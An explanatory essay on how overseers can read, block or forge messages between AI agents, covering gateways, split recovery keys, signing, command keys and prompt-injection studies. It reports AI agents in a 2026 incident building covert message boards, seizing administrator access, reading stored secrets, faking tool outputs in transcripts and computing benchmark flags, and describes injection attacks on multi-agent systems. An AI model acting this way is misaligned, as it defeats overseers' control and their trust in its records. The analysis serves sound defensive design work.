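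These rules cover whom Claude should obey, not who may read its messages. The nearest thing to a rule on reading is the first priority in Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, a summary of the constitution: Claude should not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. A Claude agent that moved a conversation to where its overseers couldn't read it would presumably break that rule. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says the constitution "doesn’t really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". This criticism overlooks the rules on subagents but is fair about communication channels. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on work with several agents.

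OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, the Spec has a new section on oversight, which says that models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

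A ban on evading monitoring would cover agents that set up a private channel to avoid a monitor. It is less clear how an agent should pass on a customer's medical records, since encrypting them is good security but might also shut the monitor out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples in the spec have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

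In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI calls communication between agents "not inherently problematic" and explains that it trains models to work together through an official tool. A model can use the tool to start a few subagents, divide up a task and exchange results. In July, by contrast, agents with unrelated tasks talked through a channel that OpenAI had not provided. On this view, overseers should give agents a channel and watch it, though that works only if the agents use no other channel.

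Neither company claims that its models always follow the rules. OpenAI concedes, in a line that KIberblick quotes, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The current web edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* contains a similar warning and adds that some specialised models don't fully fit the document. The model behind most of the July activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An overseer who wants a guarantee therefore has to build access into the channel.

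### A gateway that keeps a copy

The simplest design sends every message through a gateway, a server that stores a copy and passes the message on. Each agent encrypts its connection to the gateway rather than encrypting the message for the recipient, so the gateway can read the text. If the agents also sign their messages, the gateway can't alter or forge them, because it doesn't have their private keys.

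A gateway can also check messages before delivering them. For example, it could hold an order to delete the customer database until a person has reviewed the order. But it can check only the messages that pass through it, so the operator has to block every other connection between the agents. The gateway also keeps an archive of all these messages, which anyone who breaks in can read unless the operator encrypts it.

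### The overseer as an extra recipient

With end-to-end encryption, the overseer can be an additional recipient of each message. The coordinator's software generates a random key and encrypts the deletion order with it. It then encrypts this message key once with the worker's public key and once with the overseer's, and attaches both results. The worker and the overseer can each recover the message key with their own private key and read the order, but the relay that carries the message can't. Because the software encrypts the order itself only once, the extra recipient adds the same amount of data to a message of any length, from about a hundred to somewhat over a thousand bytes depending on the algorithm.

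A dishonest sender could attach random characters in place of the overseer's encrypted copy of the message key. The relay couldn't detect the substitution, and the overseer would discover it only when trying to open the message, perhaps months later. The worker's software can catch it if the protocol requires senders to encrypt the overseer's copy using random numbers derived from the message key. The worker has that key, so its software can repeat the encryption and reject the message if the result doesn't match the attached copy.

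That check fails if both agents want to keep the overseer out, so the operator has to run the encryption software where the models can't change it, as with signing keys. The operator should also replace the overseer's key regularly, and destroy old keys once nobody needs the records they decrypt, to limit how much anyone who steals a key could read.

### A recovery key in several hands

The overseer's key can also be split among several holders so that none of them can read messages alone, as in the US government's 1993 plan for encrypted telephones. Shamir's secret sharing can do this by setting the key as the value where a line crosses the vertical axis and giving each holder a different point on the line. Working out the key takes any two of these points.

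Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The software that sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates three points on the line, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

*y* = 7 + 5*x* (mod 11)

| Holder | *x* | 7 + 5*x* | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Outside auditor | 2 | 17 | 6 |
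| Court-appointed trustee | 3 | 22 | 0 |

The key is the value at *x* = 0, which no holder receives. If the operator and the auditor combine their shares, they can see that the line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. Going back one step from the operator's point gives the key:

1 − 5 = −4, and −4 + 11 = 7

With only one share, the operator knows just that the line has the value 1 at *x* = 1. A key of 3 would also fit, with a slope of 9, since 3 + 9 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Every key from 0 to 10 fits with some slope, so one share gives no information about the key. Real schemes replace 11 with a much larger prime, such as one with 77 digits. To require three holders instead of two, the software uses a curve with an *x*² term.

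When two holders put the key back together, whoever controls the machine they use can copy it and read every message encrypted to it, not only the one under investigation. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder use their share to calculate part of the decryption of a single message. Combining the parts decrypts that message without anyone assembling the key.

Getting the holders to agree may take hours or days, and by then the database would be gone. A split key therefore suits investigations, while a gateway can stop an order before it arrives. An operator could use both by having the gateway check each message automatically and then keep only a copy encrypted to the split key.

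### Whether OpenAI lacked access in July

None of these designs would have given OpenAI much that it didn't already have. The agents wrote their messages in plain text on a server that OpenAI ran, and around 26 May an internal team had already noticed an agent using an earlier board, along with cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which are open. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

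The agents continued until their traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the hole they had used, moved to a fresh copy of Artifactory without the old messages, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents started the new board the next day. It had been running for more than ten days when OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

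OpenAI says that when the leaders responsible for incident response dealt with the outage, they did not know about the earlier board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The people who responded on 27 June did know about the board. Better access to messages would not have helped unless the people who understood them could stop the evaluation or persuade someone else to stop it.

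### The cost of reading everything

Even with full access, the new board was hard to read. OpenAI's copy of that part of Artifactory had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to the board. Most of the board's entries were fragments of files, usually compressed. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but ran or inspected far fewer.

The plain messages were often obscure too. The first one on the board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent was requesting ideas about a software flaw it couldn't exploit, because no other part of the program used the flawed code's output. Other agents often understood messages like this at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. A human overseer doesn't share that context.

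The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in API credits over six days. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The average cost was about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although some of the money went on analysing the board. A monitor that read each message once, as it arrived, would probably cost much less, but it would have to read them before anyone knew what to look for.

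The AI readers also made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI reader that summarised one of the malicious submissions to Hugging Face didn't make clear that the submission's bland description was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, since other agents on the board had approved the submission. A monitor that accepts the agents' own approval as an excuse, as this one did, is a poor substitute for a human overseer.

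OpenAI had better results with a narrower task. Its auto-review system uses a second model to check commands that need special permissions before they run. The July evaluations did not use it, but when OpenAI later tried it on some of the transcripts, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The tests were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them knowing what had happened. Still, they suggest that a check with the power to block actions might have done more in July than a complete archive of messages. But such a check might have acted too late to catch a plan that the agents had spent two days discussing.

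### Which record to believe

Overseers who rely on transcripts need to know whether the agents could change them. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in 96 transcripts (about 7 per cent). All were small tests and easy to spot. For example, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The real number is probably higher, because the search missed at least one agent that had done the same. The researchers looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that a good enough forgery would leave no trace.

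OpenAI gives a different account, saying that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But Wijk and colleagues found the false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different set of logs. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking transcripts for cheating would have used the same kind they received, but as far as they know, OpenAI didn't run such a grader in this evaluation, so a false transcript couldn't have misled one. The disputed sentence comes from a passage about cheating in both training and evaluations, so it may not be specifically about these transcripts. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their investigation didn't extend to checking its claims. OpenAI could settle the claim about monitors by comparing the 96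 transcripts with the logs its monitors read.

The dispute also supports reading messages. The agents shared their falsification tools on the board, so an overseer who read it could have learned that the transcripts were no longer reliable. But by 19 July agents had administrator access to the machines the board ran on, and OpenAI didn't copy it until the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't rule it out. A gateway that saved each message on arrival, outside the agents' reach, would remove this doubt. Records signed by the executor would do much the same for commands.

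### Private data in the overseer's archive

Agents may pass one another far more confidential material than people would put in an email. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that searches a company's files for sales reports and financial documents to prepare a board presentation. If that agent sends the figures to another agent to make charts, a gateway keeps a copy. After a year, the gateway's archive might contain much of the information the company most wants to protect.

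The agents themselves could steal an overseer's key. On 19 July, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 secrets stored on the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself a new administrator credential. If OpenAI had kept a key to all its agents' encrypted messages in the same place, the agents might have taken that too. An overseer's key should therefore be kept on separate hardware, and preferably split into parts.

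Individual users worry instead that the operator's staff will read about their health or finances. An operator can reduce this risk by having software read everything, letting staff open only the messages it flags, and recording each one they open. It can also delete unflagged messages after a fixed time. But false alarms still expose innocent people. If the software wrongly flags one message in 1,000, an operator that handles 10 million messages a day will show its staff 10,000 private ones each day.

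### Agents with different owners

When a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's, each company can log the whole exchange from its own side without giving anyone else access. This kind of oversight is compatible with Chapman's proposal to shut out intermediaries with end-to-end encryption.

Letting a shared overseer read everything would be much more intrusive. The buyer's agent may tell a subagent the highest price the company will pay, and the supplier's agent may tell its own subagent the lowest price the supplier will accept. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. This is hard to reconcile with an intermediary that knows both limits, as a developer would if it supplied both agents and read all their traffic.

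An outside overseer has the strongest claim to access when both owners may have something to hide, for example if their agents are fixing prices. Suppose the buyer, the supplier and a regulator each hold one share of a key, and any two of them together can use it. The regulator can open the messages if either company cooperates, but in a price-fixing case neither may want to. Giving the shares to the regulator, a court and an independent auditor would solve this, but the companies would then have to trust those bodies not to read ordinary negotiations. If the companies are in different countries, they may not agree on a regulator or a court.

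A more modest rule would require each owner to keep a readable, signed record of its own agents' traffic for a set period, and to produce it under a court order. If one company leaves out a message, the other's copy will show that it existed, and the signature will show who sent it. Two companies could still agree to delete a message from both records. Regularly depositing hashes of the records with an outside party would expose the deletion without revealing any messages.

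## Whether overseers should be able to send messages in an agent's name

An overseer may see the coordinator's order to delete the customer database only after it has reached the worker. It is then too late to block the order, and the worker may ignore instructions from anyone except the coordinator. An overseer with the coordinator's private key could sign "order withdrawn" as the coordinator, and the worker's software would accept it. But once an overseer can do this, nobody else can be sure which orders really came from the coordinator.

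### What a false message could achieve

Agents on the July 2026 board took a good deal of direction from one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the second agent to call itself PHASEONE sent about 10 per cent of all work assignments during its active periods. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 random agents had received assignments that started with it. An overseer who could post under that name might have redirected hundreds of agents.

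Warnings also changed what agents did. One agent tried to trigger a reset of its own container and never reported back. Others announced that the damage was permanent and warned against repeating the test, and agents became much more cautious about forcing resets. An overseer could have posted a similar warning about any dangerous experiment, and agents could have checked it only by taking the risk themselves. But false information can backfire. One agent wrongly predicted a wave of resets and persuaded others to speed up their plans.

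An order sent openly by a human might have failed, or driven the agents to another channel. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that when OpenAI cut off the agents' earlier message board, they built another that used directory names instead of files to hold messages.

Overseers could also use false messages as tests. A forged message from a colleague, inviting an agent to cheat, would show whether the agent is willing to join in. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden defends honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. His examples don't include messages forged from other agents, but a honeypot could easily contain one.

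One writer on collusion between AI agents has tentatively suggested undercover observer agents that would infiltrate private networks. This is a weak reason to give overseers other agents' private keys, because an undercover agent can use its own. On the July board, it could have chosen a new name and, once signing began, posted its own public key. It would have hidden its purpose, but no other agent would have taken the blame for its messages. The harder problem is that it might have had to help with an attack to be accepted.

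### Why 1990s policy treated signing keys differently

In the 1990s several governments wanted a way to recover the keys to encrypted messages. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) warned that this would be costly and dangerous. It objected even more firmly to recovering signing keys, for which it saw "simply no legitimate uses." Police who want to read a message don't need to be able to sign one. Owners don't need recovery either. Losing a decryption key can make stored data unreadable, but an owner who loses a signing key can revoke it and get a new one with the same rights.

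Abelson and colleagues also argued that storing signing keys with a third party destroys non-repudiation. If an overseer has a copy of a buying agent's key, the buyer can disown any order, even if the overseer has never used the copy. They wanted people who are authorised to send the same message to have separate keys, so that an auditor can tell who sent it.

Anyone who steals the overseer's copy of an agent's key can impersonate that agent too, and the thief might be one of the agents under supervision. A store of many agents' keys is also a more attractive target than any single key.

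The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) made the distinction a principle for its member countries. Under the guidelines, governments may seek lawful access to encrypted text or the keys to it, but a key that provides only identity or integrity should not be made available without its lawful holder's consent. British law similarly lets investigators demand a decryption key, but not a key that serves only to make electronic signatures and has had no other use. This exception depends on keeping the two kinds of key separate. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that people might use one key both to encrypt their email and to sign contracts.

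These rules only partly apply to agents. An operator that lawfully holds its own agent's key could consent to using it, so the OECD principle would not stop the operator from signing as the agent. The principle would weigh against a regulator that wanted the key of a supplier's agent. The argument from need is also weaker for agents, because wiretappers only have to listen, whereas an overseer may have to stop an agent within seconds. Forging a message is one way to do that, so the case for forging depends on whether the alternatives are good enough.

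### GCHQ's silent participant

Two technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed a way to listen to encrypted chats without breaking the encryption (Levy and Robinson, 2018, *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*). A messaging company usually controls its identity system. When two people start a chat, the company's server tells each phone which public key belongs to the other person. With legal authorisation, the company could add an investigator's key and suppress the notice that someone had joined. The phones would then encrypt each message to the investigator as well.

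Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines. In their proposal, the investigator would only listen, not send messages. They rejected a global escrow key as "catastrophically dumb" and wanted a person at the company to help carry out every request.

An *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019), with 47 signatories including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, objected that the proposal would undermine authentication. Encryption is little use to people who can't tell whose keys they are encrypting to. Some apps let two users compare a "safety number", computed from both their public keys, to check that nobody has substituted a key. To hide the investigator, the company would have to change the encryption scheme or make the app mislead its users. Every user would get the altered software, so a mistake in it could expose people who were never under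 investigation.

The signatories also feared misuse by insiders. They cited a former US police officer who discovered that 104 officers had looked up her driving licence record 425 times. Three of the signatories, Bellovin, Neumann and Schneier, had also worked on the 1998 report with Abelson. Schneier (2019), in *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, notes that a rumour of a backdoor in WhatsApp had led some people to stop using it. According to Squires, in *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office*, the British government nonetheless kept Levy and Robinson's six general principles as the framework for its talks with industry.

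The same control over keys could also let someone send messages in an agent's name. A company that can secretly add a key to a chat can usually substitute one too, and then send messages as the user. An operator that runs the directory agents use to decide which keys to trust has this power over them.

But much of the harm in the GCHQ proposal came from its secrecy, which an operator's overseer may not need. The operator can list the overseer as an extra recipient and tell everyone that it reads the agents' messages. Overseers can't be as open about forging messages. They can announce that they sometimes do it, but a forged message works only if its recipient believes it is genuine.

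### Whether AI systems can believe their developers

Developers may one day need an AI system to believe them, for instance when they offer it something in return for evidence that its goals conflict with theirs. Finnveden argues that AI systems have good reason to be suspicious, because people control what the systems see and remember and often test them with invented situations. An agent might reject a sincere offer because it assumed the offer was another test.

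In one of the situations on Finnveden's list, a developer might want to relay to a model that another copy of it has agreed to a deal, and ask the model to keep its side. If developers routinely forge messages from other agents, the model has less reason to believe this. The problem would have been acute in July, when about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one model.

Finnveden would let developers continue to use some deception, such as honeypots, and suggests telling models that some of what they see is false without saying which parts. That uncertainty would provide most of the benefit of deceiving them. But he wants developers to be honest about deals, to compensate AI systems harmed by helping them, and to choose an "honesty string", a piece of text they would never put alongside a lie.

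Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the string into a pair of tags around statements that the company promises are true. Only designated administrators could use the tags. The company would filter them out of text from users and internal tools, log every known use, and publish a compliance report each quarter. The policy allows exceptions, such as false statements between the tags in pre-training data, so that a model could learn from public discussion of the policy.

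Forethought also recognises that if a developer made sure its models could always tell when a message came from the developer, researchers could no longer run useful experiments in which a user impersonates the developer. A ban on forging other agents' messages would similarly rule out some tests of collusion.

The effect of forgeries on trust would depend on the kind of order. Suppose that ignoring a genuine HOLD does ten times as much damage as obeying a false one. If a share *f* of all HOLD orders are false, the average costs are:

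obeying: *f* × 1

ignoring: (1 − *f*) × 10

An agent that wants to avoid damage should obey a HOLD as long as *f* is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The harms are reversed for a GO, because acting on a false GO does more damage than waiting, so the agent should obey only if fewer than 1/11 of GO orders, about 9 per cent, are false. Overseers could therefore forge far more HOLDs than GOs before a well-meaning agent had reason to ignore them. An agent set on finishing a forbidden task, which is the kind overseers most need to stop, would see little harm in ignoring a HOLD and would stop obeying at a much lower rate of forgery.

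### A false HOLD on the July board

OpenAI is not known to have posted a false order on the July board, but suppose that at 07:00 on 13 July, less than two hours before the agents attacked Artifactory, an overseer discovered the plan and wanted to delay it by posting a HOLD as CDA23.

At that time the board had no signatures, so the overseer could have forged an order from CDA23 just by creating a directory with CDA23's name in the text. Some agents would probably have paused, since an accidental impersonation at about that time did trigger an action. CDA23 might have noticed the false order and denied sending it, but other agents could not have told which message was genuine. CDA23 might even have been unsure whether it had sent the order, because a container reset could make an agent forget its own messages.

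The delay might have been short. CDA23 posted its key at 07:33, apparently ten minutes after a spoof. If agents responded to the overseer's message in the same way, one false HOLD might have gained some time but made later ones harder.

After 07:33, an overseer without CDA23's private key could still have posted an unsigned HOLD. CDA23's policy mentioned signatures only for future GO orders, so a cautious agent might have obeyed it. CDA23 could then have overridden the false HOLD with a signed GO. A fake signature might also have fooled any agent that didn't check it.

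Signed with a copy of CDA23's private key, the overseer's HOLD would have passed every check. CDA23 would eventually have seen a valid signature on a message it didn't remember writing, and might have warned the others that its key had leaked. The overseer could then have signed a denial in CDA23's name. Neither the warning nor the denial would have had much authority, which might have suited an overseer who wanted to break up the group. But the agents could have turned to another coordinator, and investigators reading the board later could not have told from the signatures which orders were CDA23's.

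### Shared secrets and deniable authentication

If the agents had used message authentication codes with one shared secret, an overseer would have needed only that secret to forge a HOLD from any of them. In a simplified version, the secret is the numbers 3 and 4, and the code is the remainder when 3 times the message's hash plus 4 is divided by 11. A GO with the hash 8 gets the code 6, since 3 × 8 + 4 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 6. A recipient checks the code by repeating the calculation. The recipient can also calculate that a HOLD with the hash 5 needs the code 8, and send one in CDA23's name. Real codes use much stronger calculations, but the secret needed to check a message is still enough to forge one.

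The July agents exploited this property themselves. ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on, used a message authentication code to generate its "flags", the strings that prove an agent has broken into its target. Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task, according to Wijk and colleagues. One agent confirmed the method by extracting a real flag and comparing it with the computed one.

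A separate secret for each pair of agents limits who can deceive whom. The table compares the options for a case in which one of the 19 names that had posted keys by the end of 13 July sends an order to all the others.

| Scheme | Secrets or key pairs | Codes or signatures on the order | Who else could forge the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared secret | 1 | 1 | Any of the other 18 |
| A secret for each pair | 171 | 18 | Each recipient, but only the copy addressed to itself |
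| Signatures | 19 | 1 | Nobody without the sender's private key |

Giving each pair of agents its own secret also makes deniable authentication possible, in which the recipient can be sure who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else. Suppose CDA23 and another agent have agreed on a secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. When a HOLD arrives with a valid code, the recipient knows that it didn't write the message itself, so CDA23 must have. But an investigator can't rule out that the recipient made it up. Off-the-Record Messaging, a chat protocol from 2004, also publishes old authentication secrets once the two sides have stopped using them, which lets anyone forge messages that would pass as old ones.

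Deniability would not have helped an outside overseer stop the attack. The overseer would have needed the secret for its HOLD to pass the check, and even then could have deceived only one recipient. Reaching all 1,200 agents on the board would have taken 1,199 codes of 22 characters each, or more than 26,000 characters, and the board limited the length of messages.

The design is better suited to tests. An operator that runs the worker has access to the worker's secrets, so it can forge a message from the coordinator to that worker without the coordinator's private key. The forgery can't mislead anyone else who checks the codes, and it doesn't leave a signature that others could mistake for the coordinator's. If the operator's own software does the checking, the operator doesn't need any secret, because it can make the software accept the message. But all messages become deniable, including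 a real deletion order that the operator later wants to trace.

### A key that outranks the agents

An overseer with its own command key can stop agents without forging messages in their names. The operator installs the overseer's public key in each agent's software, along with a rule that a HOLD signed by the overseer overrides any agent's GO. The HOLD needs the same protection against replay as any other signed order.

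On 13 July, such a HOLD would have come openly from OpenAI, and CDA23 could not have disowned or overridden it. But the agents on the board chose for themselves which orders to follow, and they would have learned from a message from OpenAI that people were watching. Some might have stopped, while others might have hurried or moved to another channel. Software outside the agents' reach therefore has to enforce the rule by refusing to run their commands until the overseer lifts the HOLD. Agents in July replaced part of the software that executed their commands, so a check there might not have been enough.

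The operator can also limit the key to sending HOLD. A thief could then interrupt the agents' work but couldn't order them to delete a database, whereas a copied agent key would allow both. The operator could let any one person on duty send a HOLD but require two to lift it. This makes an emergency stop quick, but one careless or malicious employee could halt everything for a while.

A command key doesn't fully solve Finnveden's problem of being believed. He knows of no cryptographic scheme that would let a language model verify, without outside tools, that someone holds a private key. The developer may control those tools and could make them report a false result. This matters little for a HOLD, because the software can enforce it whether or not the model believes it. But it matters a great deal for a promise, so Finnveden prefers a string that the model learns in training. A model that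 has seen the string might repeat it to other agents, however. Forethought's draft would have the company filter the tags out of text from internal tools, and this filter could cover the July agents' board, which they read through a tool.

### Revoking the coordinator's key

Abelson and colleagues saw revocation as the normal response to a lost signing key. Revocation can also block orders from a coordinator that has gone wrong. In July, no authority could revoke the agents' keys. Suppose OpenAI had kept the list of valid keys and the agents' software had rejected orders signed with any other key. An overseer could then have removed CDA23's key at 07:40, and any later GO signed with it would have failed.

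How much this would have stopped depends on what CDA23's ambiguous policy meant. If every GO needed CDA23's signature, the agents' own rule would have stopped new actions. If the policy covered only orders in CDA23's name, another agent could have given the GO. Revocation also wouldn't have cancelled orders that agents had already accepted, unless their software checked the key again before each action. To stop everything at once, an overseer would also have needed a command key.

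Overseers cannot use revocation or a command key to deceive an agent, so operators that want to test how agents respond to a dishonest colleague may still want to forge messages. They can keep the forgeries inside an evaluation and use identities that have never signed anything real. Before sending each forgery, the overseer could sign a statement admitting to it and deposit a hash of the statement with an outside party. Investigators could later separate the admitted forgeries from the agents' own messages, but they could not be sure that the overseer had admitted to every forgery. So if the overseer also held the key to an agent that places real orders, a supplier with a disputed order would still have to take the buyer's word for who had sent it.

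## How far signing stops injected messages

Signing is worthwhile only if it keeps harmful messages from taking effect, whoever holds the keys. In experiments, it reliably exposes messages that an outsider has altered in transit between two agents, but it does very little when an agent accepts an injected instruction and passes it on under its own signature.

### Messages altered on the way

An attacker who controls part of the network between agents can rewrite their messages without altering the agents. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, trained a language model to do this. It follows a conversation over several rounds, chooses a goal and works towards it in small edits. The researchers tested different edits on a simulated team of agents and trained the model to prefer those that scored clearly higher.

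Each edited message also had to stay close to the original. The researchers converted both versions into vectors (lists of numbers that represent the text) and required the cosine of the angle between them to exceed 0.92, where identical messages score 1. A separate test compared the subject, predicate and object of the two versions and used a threshold of 0.80.

The agents under attack ran on Llama 3.1 70B and worked on programming, research and exam questions. The attacker's goal appeared in their final answer in 72 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the structure of the team. Another language model inspected every message for tampering but missed the attack 68 to 83 per cent of the time. Because the attacker chose its own goals, these rates don't show that it could have achieved any given goal.

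Yan and colleagues didn't test signatures, which would expose even the smallest edit by an attacker without the sender's private key.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested signing on agents that turn a user's request into a decision, such as a payment schedule. An orchestrator copies the user's requirements word for word and adds to each a condition that software can test, for instance that two payments must total no more than 10. Software signs the list and sends it through a relay to the other agents. After the last agent makes the decision, software tests it against every condition. If the decision fails, the agent gets one chance to correct it before the software blocks it.

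In one experiment, the relay weakened or removed a requirement. With unsigned lists, the software checked each decision against the altered requirements. The agents therefore went ahead with a decision that broke the user's original requirements in 79 per cent of runs on Qwen3-8B, 50 per cent on gpt-oss-20b and 92 per cent on gemma-4-12b, all small open models. With signed lists this never happened, but the agents completed no tasks because the software rejected each altered list and stopped. An attacker can therefore still halt the work.

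These runs used message authentication codes with one shared key. Chen and colleagues later replayed 832 recorded lists with Ed25519 signatures and got the same verdict every time.

Signatures also help on the link between an agent and the company that runs its model. Some developers reach models through a relay, which can rewrite the tool commands in a model's reply. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) reports that monitoring for such edits catches only some of them, while a signature check rejects every substituted command.

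### Six agents and 14 attacks

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* covers a wider range of attacks on six agents that analyse financial documents. The attacker controls some of the content the agents read, but not the agents themselves.

The researchers tried 14 attacks, each with 50 different texts. They wrote the first texts by hand, expanded them with templates and revised the ones that failed. They ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate of the three. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

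Three of the attacks came through the user's input, and four through the output of tools, such as a document with hidden instructions. Four used messages between agents, for instance by imitating the format of a system message. The other three were cascading attacks, which exploit the orchestrator by making it send work to the wrong agent, corrupting the combined result or keeping a compromised task running.

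The signing defence gave each message a signature and a provenance record, which named the agent that wrote it, the task, and everyone who had contributed earlier. Recipients quarantined unsigned messages. The researchers tested this defence alone, three others alone, and all four together:

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
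| Signing with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering text that enters or leaves an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limiting each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing cut successful injections between agents by 91 per cent and added only 3 milliseconds per message. It made no difference to attacks through user input or tool output, because that text doesn't arrive in a message from another agent. Hidden instructions in documents had the highest success rate of all 14 attacks, at 48 per cent.

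The fall to 2.8 per cent is larger than the paper's explanation can account for. The paper says that signing prevents three of the four attacks on messages, because an attacker can't forge a signature. It doesn't claim this for the fourth, in which an agent writes at such length that the recipient's model loses sight of its own instructions. That attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time without signing. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left this one unchanged, the average would have been:

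(0 + 0 + 0 + 28) / 4 = 7 per cent

One of the three attacks that signing supposedly prevents also begins with a compromised agent, which would normally be able to sign its messages. Provenance records may have helped, since a recipient could distrust a message with a suspicious document in its history, but the study didn't test them separately. The researchers may instead have inserted the hostile messages directly into the channel without valid signatures, but they don't report how they delivered them. The result is therefore better evidence that signing stops outsiders than that it stops compromised agents.

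The last row has a smaller discrepancy. The paper puts the overall attack success rate with all four defences at 4.2 per cent, but the rates in its table average 3.2 per cent over the 14 attacks. The models date from 2024, and the attackers didn't adapt their texts to the new defences. The paper cites a review in which attackers who did adapt succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

### A valid signature from a misled agent

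Suppose a browsing agent visits a supplier's website to look up an invoice. An attacker has broken into the site and added a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The browsing agent treats the notice as true and sends the payments agent a message: "Pay the $8,000 invoice to the supplier's new account. I confirmed the details on its website." The browsing agent's software signs the message.

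The payments agent's software checks the signature and confirms that the key belongs to the browsing agent, nobody has altered the message, and it isn't a replay. The payments agent then sends $8,000 to the attacker. The browsing agent had also correctly reported where it found the details.

A signature settles only one of the three questions that the payments agent needs to answer:

| Question | What can answer it | Answer in this case |
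|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request? | A signature, and a reliable link between the key and the name | The browsing agent |
| May that agent ask for this? | A rule or grant from someone with the authority to set it | Yes, if it may request payments of up to $10,000 |
| Is what it says true? | Evidence from a source that the agent and the attacker don't control | No, the account isn't the supplier's |

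AP2, a payment protocol in which agents act on signed mandates, has the same gap. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that such protocols authenticate the parties and protect the documents but don't inspect the merchant's text, which may already have steered the agent.

Chen and colleagues measured how much damage this can do by adding one line to the text that the orchestrator read before the software signed its list. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. Decisions that broke the user's real requirements rose from 15 to 38 per cent of runs on Qwen3-8B, from 11 to 64 per cent on gpt-oss-20b, and from 17 to 97 per cent on gemma-4-12b. In every one of these decisions under attack, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. The software rejected any requirement that didn't quote the request word for word,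 but the injected line was already part of the request.

Chen and colleagues then designed software that runs checks before signing. It separates the user's own words from forwarded text, looks for words such as "must" that no listed requirement covers, and refuses to sign if it finds a problem. On the recorded runs, these checks blocked every bad decision that followed an injection. They also refused 46, 11 and 22 per cent of ordinary requests on the three models. Most of those requests would not have ended in a correct decision anyway, so the share of tasks completed correctly fell by at most 8 percentage points. But the researchers had used the same attack texts to draw up the word lists, so an attacker who used new wording would probably succeed more often.

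Another approach keeps a link to the user's original request. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), each prompt that an agent derives from an earlier one includes the earlier prompt's signature and a policy that the agent can tighten but not loosen. The payments agent's software could trace the payment back to the task of looking up an invoice, and reject it if the policy for that task didn't allow a change of account.

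*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) considers a legitimate key holder who signs something malicious. It recommends dividing the keys among several holders and requiring two approvals. This protects well against one dishonest employee, but less well against a page containing an injected message, because two agents that read the same page may both be misled by it.

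### Evidence and limited grants

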